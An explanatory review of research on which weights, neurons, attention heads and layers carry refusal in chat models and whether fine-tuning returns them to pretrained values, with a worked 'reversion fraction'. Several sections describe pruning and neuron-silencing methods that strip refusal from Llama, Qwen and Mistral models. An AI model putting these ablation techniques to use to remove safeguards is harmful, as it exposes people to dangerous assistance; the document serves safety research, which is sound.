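# Safety-Critical Weights in Chat Models and Whether Fine-Tuning Returns Them to Their Pretrained Values

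## What fine-tuning could do to the weights that carry refusal

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for robbing a bank. The model's weights are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Refusal depends on a small share of them, which researchers call the safety-critical weights because removing them destroys refusal but leaves general ability mostly intact.

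Developers and users often fine-tune a finished chat model, meaning they train it further on their own data. This frequently weakens refusal, even when nobody intended it to. How it changes the safety-critical weights is less settled. Fine-tuning might return them to the values they had before the model learned to refuse, move them to new values, or leave them unchanged and alter other weights in a way that cancels their effect. Anyone who wants to protect refusal needs to know which of these happens, because guarding the safety-critical weights does little good if the damage is in other weights.

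### Weights, layers and rounds of training

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, each with two main parts. Attention carries information between positions in the text, so an earlier word can affect how the model processes a later one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward network) then transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts consist mostly of matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights. The model multiplies these matrices with lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. The activations differ with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

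In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights after each batch to make the right token more probable. This produces the base model, with weights W_0. The developer then aligns the model by training it on example conversations, including refusals of harmful requests, and on human judgments of which answer is better. This produces the aligned model, with weights W_A. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) makes the same distinction between a model trained only for next-token prediction and one trained further for instruction following, human preference and safety. When a user fine-tunes the aligned model, this produces the fine-tuned model, with weights W_F.

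Subtraction gives the change that each stage made:

Δ_A = W_A − W_0 (the alignment update)

Δ_F = W_F − W_A (the fine-tuning update)

The symbols W_0, W_A and Δ_A come from *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025). Δ_A contains everything the developer changed after pretraining, including tone, formatting and general helpfulness, so undoing part of it need not undo refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues also trained base models on safe answers alone, to get an update that reflects safety more specifically. Many papers on fine-tuning use "base" for the aligned model that fine-tuning starts from, but here "base" always means W_0.

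Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that trains far fewer numbers, freezes the original weights and learns an addition to some of the matrices, built as the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 addition to it has only 65,536 trainable numbers. The model computes with the sum of the original and the addition, so the addition counts as Δ_F, and the weights the model uses can change even though the originals are frozen.

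Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column of numbers and one row, and ranks them by size. The sum of the largest few is a compact approximation of the matrix, and the directions they span form a low-rank subspace. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies SVD to Δ_A and treats its largest patterns as the part responsible for safety. "Safety-critical" can therefore refer to individual weights or to directions that involve many weights, and the arithmetic below works for either.

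### Refusal before and after fine-tuning

The usual measure of lost refusal is the attack success rate (ASR). *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of harmful test requests for which a judge, which may be a second language model, labels the model's answer unsafe. Other studies only check the answer against a list of phrases. With the list in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), an answer counts as a refusal if it contains "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but also if it contains "never" or "is not", so a full set of harmful instructions can be counted as a refusal.

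Model judges make mistakes too, and they make more on some systems than on others. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) works through an example of two systems that differ only in how accurately the judge scores their answers, and their average attack success rates come out at 46% and 60%. A gap of that size between two studies may therefore be due to judge error rather than any difference between the models.

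With that caution, it is well established that harmful fine-tuning, on examples of compliance with harmful requests, erodes refusal, and that benign fine-tuning, on data with no harmful content, often does too. In a Llama 2 model that Perin and colleagues had aligned themselves, the attack success rate (ASR) was 63% after harmful fine-tuning, 52% after training on a general instruction dataset, and 11% after training on grade-school mathematics.

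The effect of benign fine-tuning on refusal varies a great deal. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 benign fine-tunes of eight chat models, and 84 of them complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the aligned model had. Compliance rates differed by as much as 26 points between runs that used different random seeds but were otherwise identical. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained small models on the same benign material in nine languages. After training in Portuguese, one model's compliance with harmful Portuguese requests rose fourfold. The smallest model mostly became less compliant, possibly because the training had damaged its general abilities.

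The content of the data seems to matter more than training itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on its own answers to ordinary questions and, separately, on the dataset's original answers to the same questions. Training on its own answers did far less harm. Fine-tuning therefore probably doesn't affect the weights in one consistent way, and a finding about one dataset or model may not apply to another.

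### Reversion, sideways change and bypass

Take a set S of safety-critical weights, picked out in the aligned model before any fine-tuning. Suppose that fine-tuning then weakens refusal.

Under reversion, fine-tuning moves the weights in S from their aligned values back toward their base values.

In a sideways change, fine-tuning damages refusal by moving the weights in S, but the movement does not take them back toward their values in the base model.

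In a bypass, the model stops refusing because of changes to weights outside S. The safety-critical weights may still push the answer toward "I can't help with that", exactly as they did in the aligned model, but changed weights in some other layer push harder toward the opening words of a helpful answer.

Cao and colleagues' experiments include something close to a pure bypass, at least for the MLPs. In 120 of their fine-tunes, they attached LoRA only to the attention matrices, so every MLP weight kept its exact aligned value. Refusal still weakened in 66 of those models, so any safety-critical weights in the MLPs were unchanged but no longer enough to maintain it. The safety-critical weights in attention may have moved, toward their pretrained values or otherwise, but we can't tell from refusal rates.

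Real fine-tuning usually mixes these effects. A single run can move some weights in S part of the way back toward their pretrained values, shift others in unrelated directions, and change much of the rest of the network. It is therefore useful to measure how much of each occurred, and a short calculation gives the amount of reversion.

### The reversion fraction

Restrict both updates to the weights in S. Multiply them together weight by weight and add up the products, which gives their inner product. Divide by the sum of the squares of Δ_A (its squared norm), and flip the sign:

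reversion fraction = −(Δ_F · Δ_A) / ‖Δ_A‖², on S

This value comes from projecting one vector onto another. A value of 1 means that fine-tuning has undone the whole alignment update on S, and 0 means that it has undone none of it. A negative value means that fine-tuning pushed the weights further in the direction alignment had moved them.

In an example with three weights, the base values are (0.10, −0.20, 0.05) and the aligned values are (0.16, −0.11, 0.07). The alignment update is the difference, (0.06, 0.09, 0.02). Its squared norm is 0.0036 + 0.0081 + 0.0004 = 0.0121, so its length is 0.11.

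If fine-tuning changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.045, −0.01), each weight moves exactly halfway back to its pretrained value. The inner product of this change with Δ_A is −0.0018 − 0.00405 − 0.0002 = −0.00605, and dividing by 0.0121 and flipping the sign gives 0.5.

Suppose instead that the change is (0.09, −0.06, 0). This update is nearly twice as long, but the inner product is 0.0054 − 0.0054 + 0 = 0, and the fraction is also 0.

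| Fine-tuning update on S | Resulting weights | Reversion fraction | Length of update | Distance from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.03, −0.045, −0.01) | (0.13, −0.155, 0.06) | 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| (0.09, −0.06, 0) | (0.25, −0.17, 0.07) | 0 | 0.108 | 0.154 |
| Both of the above added | (0.22, −0.215, 0.06) | 0.5 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| (0, 0, 0), with changes elsewhere | (0.16, −0.11, 0.07) | 0 | 0 | 0.110 |

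In the second row, the middle weight went from −0.11 to −0.17, most of the way back to its base value of −0.20, and anyone who inspected that weight alone would report reversion. But the set as a whole ended up further from the base model than the aligned model was, because the first weight moved away by more. In the third row, fine-tuning has undone half of the alignment update, yet the weights are further from base than when it started because they also moved sideways. Distance from the base model therefore doesn't measure how much of alignment fine-tuning has undone.

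The fraction is 0 in both the second row, which is a large sideways change, and the last row, which is no change at all (called bypass if refusal was lost). The length of the update should therefore be reported with the fraction. Length also limits how large the fraction can be. If the fine-tuning update on S is a tenth as long as the alignment update, the fraction cannot exceed 0.1, even if the update points straight back at the base model. A small fraction can therefore come from a short step in the reverting direction or a long step in another direction.

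An update to only three weights has to be chosen deliberately to make the fraction exactly 0. But with millions of weights, almost any random direction is nearly perpendicular to Δ_A, so an update unrelated to alignment would produce a fraction close to 0.

The arithmetic measures how the weights moved, but classifying a case as sideways change or bypass also requires knowing which shifts weakened refusal. Full fine-tuning shifts nearly every weight a little, both inside and outside S, and a shift inside S may have had no effect on refusal.

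### Why base-like behavior does not imply base weights

It is tempting to skip the arithmetic. If a fine-tuned model answers harmful requests as its base model would, hasn't it simply gone back?

Fine-tuning needn't have returned these weights to their pretrained values, partly because many different settings of a neural network's weights compute the same thing. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey how this happens in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights without changing the output. Ten hidden units allow 3,628,800 orderings, and real layers have thousands of units. In a simple network, one can also double the weights going into a unit and halve the weights coming out without changing the output. Attention has a similar freedom, because one can transform the matrix that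 forms its "queries" and compensate in the matrix that forms its "keys". *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that in a transformer, the design behind today's chat models, each layer's feedforward network can be reordered independently of the next, so the number of equivalent settings multiplies with each layer.

A short fine-tune is unlikely to reshuffle neurons, because it starts at W_A and takes small steps. But matching a base model's refusal rate requires far less than matching its every output. The fine-tuned model only has to behave similarly on a few hundred test prompts, and a vast range of weight settings will achieve that.

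In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) showed directly that fine-tuning can restore refusal while reversing very little of the weight edit that suppressed it. They edited the weights of five chat models to suppress refusal, then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary instruction data, of which about 0.1% were refusals. The average refusal rate was 0.90 before the edit, 0.06 after it and 0.61 after fine-tuning. They measured how much of the edit fine-tuning had reversed with the reversion fraction formula, using their edit in place of Δ_A (they call the result the reversal fraction). The highest value was 0.79%, in SOLAR-10.7B, where refusal returned completely, from 0.60 originally to 0.04 after the edit and 0.62 after fine-tuning.

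In this experiment training restored refusal, whereas the usual worry is that fine-tuning removes it. The edit was a targeted deletion, not the product of safety training, and the measurement covers only the matrices that contained the edit, so the experiment does not show what happens to Δ_A. It does show that the original behavior can return completely while the weights responsible for the change stay almost exactly at their edited values.

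Behavioral evidence also suggests that a model with weakened refusal differs from one that never had any. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that such a model, given alignment data again, re-aligns substantially faster than it aligned the first time, so some effect of the earlier training must have survived. That is hard to reconcile with a complete return to W_0, but a reversion fraction of 0.5 could explain it just as well, because much of the earlier change would remain.

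### What each kind of test can tell apart

Pruning tests delete weights from the aligned model and check whether refusal disappears. They identify S, the weights that carry refusal. The other questions depend on identifying S, but pruning tests alone don't show what fine-tuning does to it. The same is true of layer tests, which look for the part of the network where the model starts to process harmful and harmless requests differently. Theories of fine-tuning can predict that S will move back toward its pretrained values or be damaged in some other direction, but researchers still have to check those predictions against real weights.

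Researchers can distinguish reversion from sideways change only by measuring the weights, because the two differ in the direction the weights move. Measurement can't show which changes made the model stop refusing, so researchers also have to intervene. In a freezing test, they hold S at its aligned values throughout fine-tuning. If the model still stops refusing, changes elsewhere were sufficient, and bypass is possible. If the model keeps refusing, movement within S was necessary in that setting, but the test doesn't show the direction of that movement.

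Restoration tests start with a fine-tuned model that has lost refusal and try to bring it back. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), for example, resets a chosen subset of the fine-tuned weights to their aligned values. If refusal returns, the changes to those weights contributed to its loss. But resetting a weight undoes any change to it, whether fine-tuning moved it back toward its pretrained value or in another direction, so a successful restoration doesn't show which of the two happened.

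Activation tests examine what a model computes on a given prompt, without changing its weights. Some check whether the model's internal states still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Others use activation patching, which copies an internal state from one model into another at a chosen layer and records whether refusal returns. These tests can distinguish a model that no longer detects harmful requests from one that detects them but complies anyway. They can also indicate the layer at which two models being compared diverge. Reversion, sideways change or bypass could each produce a model that detects harmful requests but complies.

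## Pruning tests of how few weights refusal needs

The claim that refusal depends on a small share of a chat model's weights goes back to *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers pruned two aligned models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, by setting some of their weights to zero. They looked for the smallest set of weights whose removal would end refusal without ruining the model. Engineers normally score weights by importance and prune the lowest-scoring ones, to make a model smaller and reduce the compute it needs. Wei and colleagues used these scores to look at the highest-scoring weights instead.

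Refusing also takes general ability. To turn down a request for the steps of a fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognize that fraud is a crime and write a sentence declining. Deleting the weights it needs for English will stop it from refusing, but only because it can no longer write coherently. Wei and colleagues therefore scored every weight separately for refusals and for ordinary answers, and looked for weights that matter for refusals but not much for ordinary answers.

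### How the scores work

For refusals, they used AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. They set aside 100 instructions for testing and paired the other 420 with refusals generated by Llama-2-7B-chat. For ordinary answers, they used a general instruction dataset after removing anything related to safety. They computed each score from 128 sampled prompts and their responses.

The first score, SNIP, estimates how much worse the model would predict a response if one weight were zero. The loss L(x) is −log p(response | prompt), which is small when the model finds the response probable. For the weight in row i and column j of a matrix W:

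SNIP score = average over examples of |W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij|

The gradient ∂L/∂W_ij is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight's value estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.16 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.08. The estimate is linear, so it becomes less reliable as the deletion gets larger.

The second score, Wanda, needs no gradient:

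Wanda score = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Here X_j is the list of values that the matrix's j-th input takes while the model processes the response, and ‖X_j‖ is the Euclidean norm of that list. A weight scores high if it is large in magnitude and multiplies an input that is often strongly active. Wanda estimates how much removing a weight would change the matrix's output, whereas SNIP estimates how much it would change the model's final prediction.

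To separate refusal from general ability, Wei and colleagues took the weights with the highest safety scores in each row and discarded any that also ranked among the highest for utility, their word for general ability:

S = (top q% for safety) − (top p% for utility)

They call this the set difference, and they used it with SNIP, which had done slightly better than Wanda in early trials. They also call individual weights "neurons", a word most other researchers use for a unit with many weights.

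A second method, ActSVD, looks for directions instead of single weights. It collects a matrix's outputs WX while the model processes refusals and applies SVD to them, which gives a set of output directions ordered by how much of the output they account for. If the columns of U are the leading directions, then Π = UUᵀ is a projection, and ΠW keeps only the part of the matrix that writes in those directions. Doing this for refusals gives Π^s, and doing it for ordinary answers gives Π^u. The part to remove is

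ΔW = (I − Π^u) Π^s W

where I is the identity matrix. Read from the right, Π^s W is the part of the matrix that matters most for refusals, and (I − Π^u) strips out whatever lies in the directions that ordinary answers rely on. The pruned matrix is W − ΔW. Wei and colleagues call the directions "ranks", and this orthogonal projection does for ranks what the set difference does for weights.

None of these calculations uses the base model. ActSVD works on the full aligned weights, including everything they inherited from pretraining, whereas Perin and colleagues' method starts from Δ_A.

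### What the deletions did

Wei and colleagues measured the ASR on the 100 held-out instructions, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. They measured utility as average accuracy on six tests of reading, common sense and school science. Questions on three of the tests have two answer choices and questions on the other three usually have four, so random guessing would score about 0.38.

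Before pruning, Llama-2-7B-chat had an attack success rate (ASR) near 0 and an accuracy of 0.58. Removing under 3% of its weights, chosen by set difference, raised the ASR to as high as 92% and lowered accuracy to about 0.51. Wei and colleagues describe utility as largely unaffected, but the model lost roughly a third of its accuracy above random guessing.

Removing ranks did less damage to both. With fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks removed (about 2.5%), accuracy stayed between 0.57 and 0.59, and the ASR in ordinary use reached about 70%. It exceeded 90% only under attack, for example when the researchers added a string of characters optimized to provoke compliance. The trade-off was clearer in the larger model, where most of the best rank deletions left accuracy near 0.61 and produced an ASR of 30% to 41%, while the one that reached 91% lowered accuracy to 0.52. The well-known summary of this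 work, that ASR rises from 0 to over 90% with utility mostly intact, is fair for the adversarial tests but somewhat overstates the result for ordinary use.

The effect of smaller deletions barely showed on ordinary prompts. With less than 1% of its weights removed, the 7B model still refused at least 79% of plain harmful requests, but attacks with optimized suffixes succeeded at least 94% of the time.

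The set difference was essential. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without sparing those that ordinary answers need, refusal disappeared and accuracy dropped to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important safety rank from each matrix lowered accuracy to 0.38. The weights that matter most for refusal are therefore largely weights the model needs for everything. The 3% figure is the size of a deletion that spared those shared weights and was enough to break refusal while preserving most other abilities. It doesn't measure the share of the model that takes part in refusing.

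The overlap between safety and utility was smaller in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices. Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weights for safety with the top 5% for utility, dividing the number on both lists by the number on either, and found the same pattern for ranks. They also looked for important parts by training a simple classifier on the output of each attention head. A layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices. For about half of the heads, the classifier could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But pruning the heads with the highest accuracy removed refusal less effectively than pruning the set difference. Many heads carry information about harm, but most of them are apparently not where refusal is easiest to break.

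### Neurons and attention heads

Wei and colleagues tested only the Llama-2-chat family, which they name as a limitation. Later researchers have studied other models, usually by examining units larger than single weights.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a neuron as a whole row or column of a weight matrix in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. They zeroed each neuron, measured how much the layer's output changed, and selected the neurons that mattered for every harmful request in their set. Deactivating these neurons, about 0.5% of the total, raised the average ASR from 4% to 87% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 19% to 83% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 37% to 87% in a Mistral model. Accuracy on tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by one to three points. Deactivating the same number of random neurons barely changed the ASR. In Llama 2,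 refusal largely held until about 0.3% of neurons were deactivated, then fell abruptly.

Llama-2-7B-chat has 1,024 attention heads. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled heads one at a time and measured how far the model's next-token prediction shifted. Disabling the most important head, chosen separately for each harmful request, raised the ASR from 4% to 64%. Disabling three heads chosen once for a whole dataset gave an ASR of 72%, close to the 73% they report for ActSVD.

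Zhou and colleagues count three heads as 0.018% of the model's weights, against about 5% for ActSVD, and present this as a far more precise localization. The comparison makes methods that target large units look slightly more precise than they are, because shrinking one slice of one matrix disrupts everything the head does, including what its unchanged weights contribute. Three of 1,024 heads is about 0.3%, which is closer to what the other methods report.

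The broadest evidence for newer models comes from *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* by Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026). They identified the 0.1% of intermediate MLP neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and set those activations to zero while the model ran. This has the same effect as deleting the neurons' output weights. In eight Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 1 to 72 billion weights, refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts fell from 78–93% to 2–58%, falling by more than half in six of the models. Average accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed within a point of the original.

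In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked a different question, one closer to what alignment changes. They trained base models to follow instructions, then gave them a separate round of safety training. They ranked MLP neurons by how much their activations differed before and after the safety training. Then they copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons from the safety-trained model into the instruction-tuned model as it generated answers. This recovered over 90% of the improvement in safety, as scored by a separate model, while copying random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The result shows that these neurons are enough to produce safer answers, but not that the safety-trained model would fail without them.

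| Study | Unit | Share | Models | Intervention and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weights | Under 3% | Llama-2-7B-chat | Deleted: ASR from near 0 to as high as 92% |
| Wei and colleagues | Ranks | About 2.5% | Llama-2-7B-chat | Deleted: ASR from near 0 to about 70% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rows and columns of matrices | About 0.5% | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral | Deleted: ASR from 4–37% to 83–87% |
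| Zhou and colleagues | Attention heads | 3 of 1,024 | Llama-2-7B-chat | Disabled: ASR reached 72% |
| Herring and colleagues | MLP neurons | 0.1% | Eight Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models | Silenced: refusal from 78–93% to 2–58% |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | 3–6% | Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma | Copied in: over 90% of safety recovered |

The percentages in the third column have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the methods by precision. The table does show that in every model family tested, at least one study found a small set of components with a large effect on refusal.

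The size of the effect is less certain, because several of these studies only checked for refusal phrases. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) silenced 50 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, 0.014% of the total. This changed the format of the answer on 80% of 520 AdvBench prompts, but the model complied with almost none of them. It had switched to a different way of refusing, which a phrase list could easily have scored as a collapse of safety. Herring and colleagues also had a second model grade their answers for harmful content. Those grades rose by an average of only 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models, much less than the drop in refusals would suggest.

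### Whether the methods find the same weights

Different methods mostly find refusal in different places, whereas they should converge if it had one fixed location. Zhao and colleagues found 77% of Llama 2's safety neurons in attention, while Wei and colleagues found refusal easier to separate from other abilities in the MLPs. Zhao and colleagues could break refusal by deactivating neurons in roughly the first third of Llama 2's layers, but the neurons Herring and colleagues found are mostly in the last tenth of the network.

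Part of this probably comes from what each method selects. Zhao and colleagues select neurons that strongly affect how the model processes every harmful request, which favors parts that interpret the text. Herring and colleagues compare harmful with harmless prompts at the final token, just before the answer starts, which favors parts that act on the distinction. Refusal needs both kinds of parts, so damage to either could disable it.

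Even a single method selects different weights or neurons when given different data. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran several of these methods with ten different sets of harmful requests. They measured each method's overlap as the number of weights or neurons selected with all ten sets, divided by the number selected with at least one. The overlap was between 0.28 and 0.46 for SNIP, depending on the model and the cutoff. It was between 0.55 and 0.72 for Wanda and between 0.48 and 0.62 for Zhao and colleagues' neurons.

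This measure is demanding because a weight missing from even one dataset's selection is excluded. Ten random selections of 1% would have practically nothing in common, so the methods are finding something real. But when Li and colleagues removed the weights that also matter for ordinary requests, the overlap fell sharply, to between 0.15 and 0.26 for SNIP and between 0.14 and 0.19 for the neurons. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the neuron overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16. These figures imply that nearly nine in ten of the neurons shared by all ten datasets were also important for ordinary requests. The overlap therefore largely reflects general ability, which fits Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that safety has no distinct subspace.

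The weights selected also depend on the topic of the requests. When each dataset covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda selected more of the same weights for kinds of harm that were closer in meaning. Safety neurons also vary by language. Zhao and colleagues compared them in five languages and found that the overlap was typically below 30%. The set S in the reversion fraction therefore depends on the prompts used to choose it, and a fraction measured on one choice of S may not hold for another.

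Lists that disagree can all be correct. If refusing takes several steps, deleting the weights behind any one of them could stop it, and different methods may break it at different steps. A model may also have more than one way to produce refusal. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two methods for tracing a model's output back to rows of its weight matrices. The two methods shared only a small fraction of their top-ranked rows, yet a one-time edit to either selection could make a model refuse. Which method worked better depended on whether the model was a Llama or a Qwen.

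Training may also affect how few weights refusal needs. *Mask2Shield* (2026) describes training a model to withstand the deletion of neurons. With neuron scores recomputed for the new model, removing the 5% of MLP neurons most associated with refusal led to only 18 successful attacks in 313 attempts, and a judge considered 213 of the 313 answers valid text. At 10%, none of the answers were valid. Deletion destroyed that model's language before its refusal, so an aligned model probably need not have a small set of neurons whose removal disables refusal.

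### Setting a weight to zero and resetting it

Pruning experiments are often cited to explain why fine-tuning removes refusal so easily, a link that Wei and colleagues also suggest. However, the experiments have a basic limitation as evidence about reversion, because pruning sets a weight to zero rather than to its value in the base model.

The three weights from the earlier example show how much this matters.

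| Weight | Base value | Aligned value | Change if zeroed | Change if reset to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| Second | −0.20 | −0.11 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

Zeroing moves the first and third weights well past their base values. It moves the second weight even further from its base value of −0.20 than alignment had. Treating zeroing as an update gives a reversion fraction of 0.09. Almost all of the change is perpendicular to the direction back to the base model, and the weights end up about twice as far from the base model as they were before.

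In the approximation behind SNIP, a small change to one weight changes the loss on refusals by about the gradient times that change. Pruning changes the weight by −W_A, returning it to its base value changes it by −Δ_A, and fine-tuning changes it by Δ_F. If alignment never changed a weight, its Δ_A is zero and resetting it does nothing. That weight can still have a high SNIP score if pretraining gave it a large value and the model uses it when refusing.

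Zhou and colleagues tested this difference on real weights. They replaced only the attention weights of an aligned model with those of the base model, which gives those weights a reversion fraction of exactly 1. The model remained nearly as safe as before, even though disabling a few attention heads had been enough to destroy refusal. Refusal therefore needed those heads but didn't need the changes alignment had made to them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the heads' role in safety comes mainly from pretraining, and they point out that Llama-2-chat and Vicuna, two chat models built on the same base model, share many safety heads.

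At least in that experiment, a fine-tune that did nothing but return every attention weight to its pretrained value would have left refusal mostly in place. The experiment doesn't rule out reversion as a cause of lost refusal, because the MLPs kept their aligned values and may have been enough to maintain refusal. Zhou and colleagues don't report the natural counterpart, which would reset the MLPs and keep the aligned attention weights.

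Whether an attention head counts as safety-critical depends on how researchers disable it. Zhou and colleagues tried two methods. The first shrank the matrices that determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, so that it weighted them all equally. The second shrank the head's output to almost nothing. With heads chosen for a whole dataset, the first method raised the attack success rate on two test sets by an average of 68 and 63 points, and the second raised it by 2 and 0. The two methods also produced almost entirely different lists of the ten most important heads in Llama 2. Neither method replaces the head with the base model's version.

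Herring and colleagues' comparison with base models supports the same conclusion as the attention experiment. They repeated their search in the base version of each model and again found neurons, concentrated in the same late layers, whose activations differed between harmful and harmless prompts. Silencing or amplifying these neurons changed what the base models wrote about but never made them start refusing. The amplification result is stronger evidence than the silencing result, because base models rarely refuse and silencing therefore had little refusal to remove. Herring and colleagues infer that alignment connected a distinction already present in the base model to refusal. If so, the largest alignment changes could be in the weights that use these neurons' output rather than in the neurons that pruning identifies.

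Zhao and colleagues showed that training a small set of neurons can also be enough to create refusal. They trained only the safety neurons of base models on examples of refusals, and the average ASR across four kinds of attack fell from 99% to 5% in Llama 2 and from 100% to about 14% in Llama 3 and Mistral. Ordinary alignment trains the whole model, though, so this result doesn't show that it concentrates its changes in those neurons.

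Pruning results are even weaker evidence of what later fine-tuning will do. The gradient in the SNIP score comes from refusals, while fine-tuning follows the gradient of the loss on the user's own data. A weight can be essential for refusal and still hardly move during fine-tuning, because those data produce little gradient for it. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning still removed refusal when they froze the safety-critical weights.

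Zhao and colleagues suspect that the neurons most at risk are those that refusal shares with general ability, since training on almost any new task is likely to adjust them. The set difference is designed to exclude these shared neurons. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the weights that pruning isolates most cleanly as safety-critical could be among those less likely to be disturbed by benign fine-tuning.

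## Layer tests of where refusal sits in the network

Pruning identifies weights and neurons scattered through the whole model. Other researchers have asked which of a model's few dozen layers refusal depends on. In the best-known study, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) report that a short run of adjacent layers in the middle of the network is crucial for distinguishing harmful questions from harmless ones. They call these the safety layers and propose holding them fixed during fine-tuning to protect refusal. This proposal assumes that the layers identified from activations also contain the weights responsible for refusal.

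### Finding the band

Li, Yao and colleagues gave each model 100 harmless and 100 harmful questions. After every layer, they recorded the hidden state, which is the list of numbers the layer passes on, at the last token of the prompt. Only this position has access to the entire prompt, because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The chat format puts the same token there for every question, so any difference between two prompts' hidden states at that position must come from the earlier words.

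They compared pairs of hidden states, a and b, with cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Any two questions differ in topic, so random pairs of harmless questions were the baseline. The other pairs each had one harmless question and one harmful one. If the harmless pairs average a similarity of 0.9 at some layer (an angle of about 26 degrees) and the mixed pairs average 0.7 (about 46 degrees), the gap at that layer is about 20 degrees.

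The two curves coincide in the first few layers. The gap between them then widens quickly over several layers before leveling off. The layers where the gap widens are the first estimate of the safety layers.

To refine this estimate, the researchers used over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?" They multiplied all the weights in a candidate band of layers by a constant and counted how many of 731 such questions the model refused. Then they extended the band by one layer and counted again. They reasoned that amplifying a safety layer should make the model more cautious, while amplifying an irrelevant layer should dilute the effect, so refusals should peak when the band ends at the last safety layer. For Phi-3-mini, they instead multiplied the weights by 0.8 and looked for the lowest count.

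Gahyun Baek's slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* list the final bands:

| Model | Layers in total | Safety layers | Share of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 6–14 | 28% |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6–11 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11–15 | 16% |

These bands are large compared with the sets of weights that pruning identifies. The seven layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct hold about 1.5 billion weights, nearly a fifth of the model, whereas Wei and colleagues broke refusal in Llama 2 by deleting under 3% of its weights.

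Phi-3-mini has no public base model, but the other three do. Li, Yao and colleagues drew the same curves for those base models, found no middle-layer gap, and concluded that alignment creates the safety layers. But Herring and colleagues found neurons in base models that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Both results can be true, because cosine similarity is computed over the whole hidden state, which has thousands of numbers, and a distinction carried by a few of them would hardly affect it. Alignment may have enlarged a difference that was already there.

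### Whether the bands hold up

Li, Su and colleagues, who also measured the overlap between the pruning methods' selections, repeated both steps on the same four models. The separation between the curves replicated well. When they replaced the harmful questions with each of nine other sets, the curves went through the same three phases at nearly the same depths.

The refinement by scaling did not replicate. The replication counted refusals with a list of refusal phrases and, separately, with GPT-4 as a judge, because the original code for deciding what counts as a refusal was unavailable. Neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for Llama 2, even with its weights unscaled. In Phi-3-mini, the lowest count seemed to come when the band reached the last layer, far beyond layer 15. GPT-4 agreed closely with a human rater, so judging mistakes probably don't explain the mismatch,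 though a different definition of refusal might.

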